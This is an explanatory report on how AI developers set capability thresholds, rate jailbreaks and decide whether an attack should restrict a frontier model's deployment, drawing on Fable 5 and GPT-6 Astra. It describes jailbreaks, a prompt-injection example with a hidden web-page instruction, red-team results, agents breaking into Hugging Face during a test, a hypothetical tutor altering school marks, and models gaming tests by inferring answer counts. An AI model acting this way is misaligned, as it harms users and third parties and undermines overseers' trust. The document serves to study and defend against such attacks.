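# When a newly found attack on an AI model should restrict its deployment: thresholds, severity ratings and who decides

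## How thresholds, safeguards and attacks fit together

Large language models are AI systems that answer requests in text or computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks by operating other software. The most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models, can help attackers as well as everyone else. For example, a model that finds security flaws in a program helps both the people who repair it and the people who want to break in. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore release some models to the public only with safeguards. Outsiders keep finding ways past those safeguards, and each time the company has to decide how much the finding matters and whether the model can stay available as it is. The question reached the general news in June 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government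 standoff*, Bove (2026) called the suspension a standoff between the company and the US government.

### The basic terms

A harmless example, an AI homework tutor on a school's website, can illustrate most of the terms. The tutor is allowed to give hints but not finished answers.

The school enforces that rule with a **safeguard**, which is any measure that stops people from misusing a model once it is in use. The school might train the tutor to decline when a pupil asks for the solution, which developers call refusal training, or suspend the accounts of pupils who keep asking. Developers of frontier models use many such measures together. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines refusal training with identity checks, automated screening of requests and answers, account bans, cash rewards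 for people who report attacks, and repairs every 24 hours.

The automated screening is done by a **classifier**, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the school, a classifier would check each reply before the pupil sees it and block any that contains a full solution. It would sometimes block a reply that only looked like a full solution, which is called a false positive. Developers deliberately accept many false positives. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably innocent, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably innocent requests the safety margin.

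A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a pupil finds a phrasing that makes the tutor solve question 4 of the geometry worksheet and nothing else, that is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would be a paragraph that pupils can paste, unchanged, in front of any question in any subject to get the finished answer.

Sources define a "universal" jailbreak differently. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, applies the word when the same added text works across many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal once it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Clymer and colleagues have a stricter definition than either, requiring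 the answers to be the same as unrestricted access would give. A technique that works on most cybersecurity requests but lowers the quality of the answers could be universal for FAR.AI and not for Clymer and colleagues. A developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret until the developer says which definition it means.

The remaining two terms concern the developer's own commitments. A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance, promising to add stronger safeguards or limit the release if a model reaches it. The school might decide before term that any tutor able to solve the whole final exam must have a classifier on its replies. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, collects real thresholds, including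 Amazon's. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" in discovering valuable new software flaws and automating their exploitation.

**Restricted deployment** means any limit on who may use a model or what they may use it for. The school could switch off help with mathematics, admit only teachers, or take the tutor offline.

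### Why a developer may release a dangerous model

Developers justify the release of a model above a capability threshold by an argument with two premises:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help someone cause serious harm.
2. The safeguards block that help.
3. Therefore the developer may release the model, with the safeguards in place.

A developer can justify releasing a weaker model by testing it and showing that it lacks the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case, a safety case being a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Once a model has the ability, the developer can no longer make an inability case and must rely on safeguards to justify the release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the same sequence as ordinary practice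 among the Forum's member companies, which first establish whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's releases of June 2026 are an example of this reasoning. The company released the same underlying model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public and said this was safe because of the safeguards, which it described as the strongest it had ever applied. Premise 1 held for both versions, but Anthropic relied less on premise 2 for Mythos 5 and restricted who could use it.

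A jailbreak attacks premise 2 and leaves premise 1 standing. Clymer and colleagues supply a model that makes the effect exact. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that a would-be attacker succeeds after investing time $t$, let $f_T(t)$ describe how much time such people are willing to invest, let $a$ be the number of attempts a year and $D$ the damage from one success. The yearly risk is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

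The developer works out $R$ for a world without the model and again for a world with it. The difference is the risk that the release adds. Safeguards enter through one equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Here "pre" marks the model without safeguards and "post" the model with them, $r$ is the number of dangerous requests the attacker gets answered, $Q$ is the number of such requests the attacker can put to the unprotected model per day, and $E(r)$ is the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers and could get ten a day from the unprotected model, so the work would take two days. If getting 20 requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 32 days with the protected model as after two days with the unprotected one, and many people will have given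 up before day 32. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, $E(r)$ drops to almost zero, the 32 days shrink to about two, and the public in effect has the unprotected model, even though the model itself has not changed.

If the same attack is run on a model without dangerous abilities, releasing that model adds no risk even with $E(r)$ at zero, because $p_{\text{pre}}$ is no higher than the chance of success without any model. A pupil who breaks the homework tutor gets some finished homework, but the case for releasing the tutor still holds because it never depended on premise 2.

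Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its numerical results deserve little trust. The model's structure is more useful, and it shows two things that the three-step argument does not.

Premise 2 is a matter of degree, because safeguards can be harder or easier to get past. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute attacks models to test them, says the team has broken every model it has tried. One model took about ten minutes, and another released six months later took over seven hours. A developer can honestly claim that getting past its safeguards takes more effort than nearly all attackers will make, but not that the safeguards block all dangerous help. The developer should expect some jailbreaks, so finding a new one doesn't in itself refute the claim about effort. A new jailbreak matters to the extent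 that it reduces the effort required.

A developer may also have time to repair its safeguards before cutting off any users. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak and found that, with their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because the misuse they considered takes an amateur weeks or months of work. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and the three-month estimate doesn't apply to those harms.

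The argument also assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Davies reports much less progress where attackers can work directly on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer protect the model by repairing a classifier or withdrawing access.

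### Three different events that people call attacks

News reports use "attack" for at least three things, and the remedies differ.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The pupil manipulates the tutor to get the forbidden answer. Jailbreaks are the main subject here because they are the attacks that undo premise 2.

In a **prompt injection**, an outsider hijacks a model that is acting for somebody else. Suppose a pupil asks the tutor to summarise a web page about volcanoes, and the page contains a hidden line telling any AI system to recommend a particular brand of pencil. The tutor recommends the pencils, and the pupil, who did nothing wrong, may never notice. The security company Gray Swan (2026), which publishes comparisons of AI models, measures resistance to such instructions separately from chemical and biological misuse. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini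 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Prompt injection needs different handling from a jailbreak because the usual responses, banning accounts and verifying users' identities, act on the user, who is the victim, and not on the attacker, who may be the author of a web page. Capability thresholds are also a poor guide. Forwarding someone's private mail to a stranger takes no expertise, so a model far below every threshold can do it if its user has given it access to the mailbox. The damage depends mainly on what the model is allowed to access, so the more direct remedies are narrower permissions and sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment). The Frontier Model Forum lists both among its access controls.

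The two events can overlap, since hidden text on a web page may itself contain a jailbreak. People also use the terms loosely. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an industry test, reports a system's safety rating after a "prompt injection attack" as the "Jailbreak score". Identifying the attacker is therefore a safer way to tell the two events apart than relying on the label.

In the remaining case, the model attacks another system although no user wanted it to and no outsider planted instructions to do so. For example, a teacher asks the tutor to help a pupil get better marks, and the tutor breaks into the school's database and changes the marks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' safety policies distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that arise from a model's own cyber abilities. There is no jailbreak to patch in this case, so the developer has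 to look at the model's training and at the limits on what it can access. The argument for release in the previous section depends on the assumption that this will not happen. Clymer and colleagues list among their evidence that their hypothetical assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. That assumption gets harder to defend for a model near the threshold, common in the industry, for carrying out a cyberattack from beginning to end without human help.

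### How dangerous the model is, and how serious the attack is

A capability threshold is different from the threshold for responding to an attack, though discussions of jailbreaks regularly confuse them. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, which the developer assesses before release. The threshold for responding to an attack concerns what a particular jailbreak gives an attacker who could not get it elsewhere, which nobody can assess until the jailbreak exists. The industry's own arrangements for sharing information also separate the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* puts jailbreaks under vulnerabilities and has a separate category, "capabilities of concern", for abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

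A jailbreak cannot extract an ability that the model lacks, so the model's capabilities limit how serious any attack on it can be. But a jailbreak of even the most dangerous model may do little harm. Anthropic gives the example of techniques that make its Claude models reveal their system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes for them. Anthropic does not try to prevent this, and publishes the instructions itself.

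A jailbreak's seriousness can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to discover the flaw that month, and assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. By this measure, if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the well-defended model become less serious, even though the public is in more danger than before.

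A low score does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless. Under the rating scheme that the Frontier Model Forum released for comment in November 2026, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports the Forum's warning that developers should still handle such a flaw through their ordinary procedures.

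Confusing the two thresholds leads people either to restrict a model too hastily or to underestimate its danger. When a researcher breaks the safeguards of a model above a capability threshold, whether the model should come offline at once depends partly on what the researcher got out of it. Even if that was only routine material, the model could still be dangerous, because the next jailbreak may extract something more harmful.

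### The decisions a developer faces

In practice the developer has to settle these matters roughly in this order:

1. **What level of ability is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and does the new model reach it?** The developer should fix the level before it sees the test results.
2. **How much skill, time or money does it take to get past the safeguards?** GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that developers lean on safeguards more and more while having no agreed way to judge whether they are effective.
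3. **Is the remaining risk acceptable, and for which users?** The answer may be a public release, a release to vetted partners, or none.
4. **When someone reports an attack, does it work, and is it a jailbreak at all?** The report has to arrive first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to make one.
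5. **How serious is it?** This means comparing what the jailbreak unlocks with what an attacker could already get from other tools.
6. **Who is in charge of the response, and whom outside the company must they tell?**
7. **Should the company repair the safeguard, limit access or withdraw the model?** Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and Clymer and colleagues keep restriction for the extreme case. A repair that makes a classifier stricter has its own price in false positives.
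8. **If the company restricts the model, what evidence would justify lifting the restriction?**

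## Setting capability thresholds before release

To set a threshold for when a model is too dangerous, a developer first has to choose what to measure. It could count any model as dangerous if its training used more than a fixed amount of computing power. That is easy to check, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. The developer could instead limit the risk itself, such as the yearly probability of catastrophe. This is the most direct measure, but the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. Most developers therefore base their thresholds on what the model can do, which tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to test than a probability.

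Crossing a capability threshold doesn't by itself forbid a release, because the threshold describes the model without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) has a separate threshold for acceptable deployment, which applies once the developer has added safeguards.

### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI has in mind harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

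In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with every tool available in 2021. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

The cybersecurity levels depend more on how much the model can do alone. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For Critical, OpenAI gives two alternative conditions:

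1. Working without a person's help, the model can find and develop zero-day exploits of every severity against many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protections switched on.
2. The model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, when a person has given it only a general goal.

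OpenAI also has different duties at each level. It must protect a High model against misuse before releasing it, and secure the model itself while developing it. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

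Other developers have set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and the table below paraphrases several of them.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks |
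| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from beginning to end |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can repair them |
| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable a well-resourced expert to carry out new strategies against hardened targets |

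The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it coached a beginner through finding and exploiting a major flaw, even if it needed the beginner at the keyboard throughout. OpenAI would not, because its conditions for Critical require the model to work without a person guiding it.

The definitions also differ in how directly anyone can test them. Engineers can test Meta's Cyber 1 almost directly by building a copy of a well-protected corporate network and seeing whether a model breaks in. Google DeepMind's threshold is about added expected harm. No test of a model measures that directly, so someone has to use the test results to forecast what attackers would do with the model.

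The table doesn't establish whether Anthropic now has a formal cyber threshold. The Forum lists Anthropic's entry as a capability threshold, but Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the Forum's cut-off date. The entry shows that Anthropic had cyberattacks on its list at the start of the year, but the current policy may not tie any fixed safeguard to them.

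### How a definition becomes a test

Developers start from a threat model, an account of who might attack what, by which steps, and where a capable AI system would make the difference. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today. If most would-be attackers fail because they cannot find an unknown flaw, a model that finds such flaws helps them far more than one that writes convincing phishing emails.

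They then choose tasks that stand in for those steps, because they can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger simulated network that the model can cross only by completing a chain of such steps. In a controlled trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools, and the difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helped. Several of the definitions in the table concern help to a person, which only the trial measures.

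OpenAI uses two kinds of tests. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and decides beforehand what score would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. Its "deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include expert testing and outside evaluations. For both, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

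### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity classification for its models rose from High to Critical between February and September 2026. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was assuming new models could reach High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model called Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

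OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives enough detail to follow how OpenAI moved from threat model to judgement.

The threat model had three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It assessed whole campaigns rather than single requests, because an attacker can spread harmless-looking steps over several accounts and combine the answers.

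OpenAI had to replace many of its automated tests. It had used an internal capture-the-flag collection and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench to assess whether models reached the High threshold, but recent models did so well on both that their scores no longer differed enough to compare them. One of the replacements, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets partial credit for progress and full marks for taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

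OpenAI questioned that score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw from memory, and used that one to break in. The score therefore reflected a mixture of skill and memory. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported. This is better evidence, since Astra could not have memorised an attack on a flaw that was not yet public.

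On other tests, some of them run by the outside security company Irregular, Astra compared with its predecessor as follows.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software of the kind used to contain AI systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
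| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These results show a large improvement, but a model could improve this much and still be rated High. OpenAI's own experts led the tests that most closely matched the wording of the Critical threshold. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser. They could step in for safety and check the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating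 system within 12 hours.

OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra met the Critical threshold. That was a judgement, because the results don't quite meet the definition, which requires success in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts describe two targets. Irregular's findings give some support for "many", since Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI is reasonably withholding the names and detailed configurations of the products its experts tested, because some may still be unrepaired. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's "hardened" means the same thing as Irregular's "fully hardened".

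A strict reader could argue that Astra fell just short of the definition of Critical. OpenAI's decision to call it Critical anyway seems right, because a model that can break a current browser unaided is far closer to that definition than to the attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets that qualify as High. But the rating depended on OpenAI's interpretation of the definition, and another company could have decided differently.

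### Why the line is hard to draw

Part of the difficulty is that developers set thresholds using terms like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, where uplift is the industry's word for the help a model adds. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these terms have no agreed definitions, so each company decides for itself how much help is too much. It is equally unclear whether uplift should mean a little help to many beginners or a lot of help to one group capable of a large attack. Most thresholds focus on beginners, although the Forum notes that highly skilled and well-funded attackers may be capable of the greatest harm.

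Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed one, the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross it even when a rival's product already offers the same help. A developer could instead compare its model with whatever is available today, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If each new release may add one unit of risk to what existing models allow, ten releases can add ten units while every developer stays within its limit. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it holds a careful company back while less careful ones proceed.

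OpenAI leaves its capability threshold unchanged but allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The size of the harm has surprisingly little effect on where a capability threshold is set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. Yet its top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated the thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent,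 they should differ between the two documents. OpenAI probably chose the threshold to mark a recognisable jump in ability and attached the estimate of harm separately.

A capability threshold also cannot separate offensive from defensive use, because it describes the model and not the person using it. Defenders want the same skill that put Astra at the Critical level. After the expert tests, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and repairs for the flaws it had just exploited, and sent the findings to the affected developers.

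The tests only approximate real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told that there is something to find and what it looks like, which a real attacker often doesn't know. The Frontier Model Forum adds that cyber ranges may have no defenders, so a noisy attack that a security team would have stopped can count as a success. These tests overstate the model's ability, but others may understate it. A model that cannot finish an artificial puzzle may still be useful to an expert who can do the part it gets wrong.

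Tests of biological ability measure the threat even less directly. OpenAI checks for Critical biological ability partly by asking the model to predict how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. It set the warning threshold at a score of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says setting such a threshold is difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scored 0.60 would be. Such tests can also fail for trivial reasons. OpenAI retired an older one partly because some development versions of its models had inferred how many correct answers to expect from a setting's name in the test software.

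Results also depend on how much time, money and equipment the tester allows. Astra's first attack on the browser took 29 hours at the highest effort setting, with up to 64 copies available to share the work. If the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry without being noticed, and the second when the attacker has only one chance. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with its predecessor, assuming equal prices for the same amount of text. A threat model therefore has to include the attacker's budget, and that figure has to be revised as prices fall.

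Finally, once strong models all get full marks on a test, it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. Testing with newer flaws helps only for a while, because published flaws end up in the training data of later models. Developers therefore have to keep replacing the evidence for their thresholds, which makes it hard to show that a model rated High in February was as dangerous as another rated High in July.

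Having only two levels, High and Critical, makes this worse. OpenAI's original framework also had Low and Medium, which the 2025 version dropped. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that those levels triggered little in practice but argues that they helped people think about how capable a model was. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High, so the label did not show how close OpenAI's models had come to Critical before August.

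### Acting on what cannot be ruled out

OpenAI says "cannot rule out" because of what its tests can show. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help to show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model that fails simple exploitation tasks is very unlikely to break a hardened browser, but one that passes them might or might not be able to. As models improve, the developer therefore loses its evidence that they are safe some time before it has evidence that they are dangerous. Until then, it can wait for slower expert tests or act as if the model had reached the threshold.

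When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a higher capability level, its policy has been to act without waiting for certainty. It announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra 25 days before the model was designated Critical. If the company had waited, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model under controls meant for a High one. Instead it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the model, began to monitor every use in which Astra could operate other software, and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements.

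In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model can do damage before it is released.

Precautions take computing power and can disrupt customers' work, so a developer cannot simply treat every model as Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

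The objection to acting on precaution is that it leaves too much to the developer's discretion. The "cannot rule out" standard has no score attached, so OpenAI decides whether its doubts are serious enough to act on. Under its framework, the determination rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the 2025 version appeared, complained that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The post also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

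OpenAI used its discretion cautiously when it designated Astra Critical on evidence that a less careful company might have called inconclusive. Its response to the designation is more open to criticism. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising to make the update, while some training and testing of Astra continued under new controls. Two weeks later it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

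OpenAI wrote the controls it introduced in August while the model that had to meet them was already in development, which is what setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent. The controls may well have been adequate, and OpenAI can reply that they were the missing standard and that it paused the work that fell short of them.

OpenAI has since added more formal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and a safety review that each model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI also says that it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so it is evidently not using its discretion only to speed up releases. But outsiders can check such a decision only against requirements published beforehand, and for Critical cyber ability the 2025 framework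 contained nothing more specific than the promise to halt.

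## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to break

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer needs to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' risk model, this effort is $E(r)$, the time an attacker needs to get $r$ dangerous requests answered. Developers estimate it by **red-teaming**, which means inviting people to attack the system, or running programs that attack it automatically, and recording what works and how long it takes.

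In 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, while experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed one in six hours. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI used a fixed list of attacks, AISI's experts could adapt their attacks after each failure, and OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer out of the model. It is easy to calculate and works well for comparing two versions of a safeguard against the same attacks. But it is a poor general measure of robustness because it depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose.

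*aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, shows how much a model's measured resistance can depend on the attack used. It scores resistance to three sets of attacks out of 100. Google's Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 on two of them but 20 on the third, in which the attack adapts to the model's replies. Its overall score of 70 doesn't reveal that weakness. The top overall score, 99.5, went to a version of Qwen3.5, a family of models with published weights. Its resistance to clever prompts would not stop a determined attacker, who could alter the weights to remove the safeguards.

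Averaging over harm areas also hides where a model is weak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies confirm it. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model after Fable 5, succeeded in exploit development and ransomware, where the success rates for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 stayed near zero. In psychological manipulation, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model over cyberattacks needs the cyber figure, because an average across all ten categories could move in the opposite direction.

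A low rate per attempt can also give false comfort. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes $k$ of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) partly accounts for repeated attempts. It replaces an older benchmark with conversations in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate, and it reports how often the model resists attack in the worst case.

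Testers also have to say whether they attacked the model alone or the model with its classifiers, because getting past a model's own refusal is usually easier than getting past a separate system that checks the answer. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that this distinction was part of the dispute over alleged jailbreaks of Fable 5 after its launch. The MLCommons "Jailbreak score" rates a system after an attack and is hard to interpret without the rating from before the attack. A system that answers many harmful requests without any attack would get a poor score even if the attack made no difference.

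### How much of a harm area an attack unlocks

An attacker planning a complex crime needs answers to many questions. Testers therefore also measure how many different requests a single attack unlocks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes a series of such tests on Anthropic's classifiers. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of points that a useful answer should contain, and counted the answer as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

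The final system in the series protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

"No universal jailbreak" is accurate, but only by that definition. The one successful attack must have answered six or seven of the eight questions, so it might well have counted as universal by FAR.AI's looser bar of three quarters. Anthropic's test also requires half the detail, so an answer with 45% of the points counts as a failure even if the attacker could look up the missing points.

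Graders can also mistake detail for correctness. Graders following the instructions in Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), check whether an answer covers enough of the listed topics, uses the right terms in the right context and gives concrete steps. A confident answer with a fatal mistake could pass, and an unusual method that works could fail because it is not on the list.

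Answering questions is only part of the danger from a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes tests built around whole tasks, such as developing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if testers failed to get a task done, the cause was probably the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability.

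Within a few hours, AISI's experts got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish one. So whether they had broken the safeguards by the time Fable 5 was released depends on whether the measure is getting single answers or reliably completing a whole task. Completing a task is closer to the harm Anthropic was trying to prevent, though an attacker who is already skilled may need only the answers.

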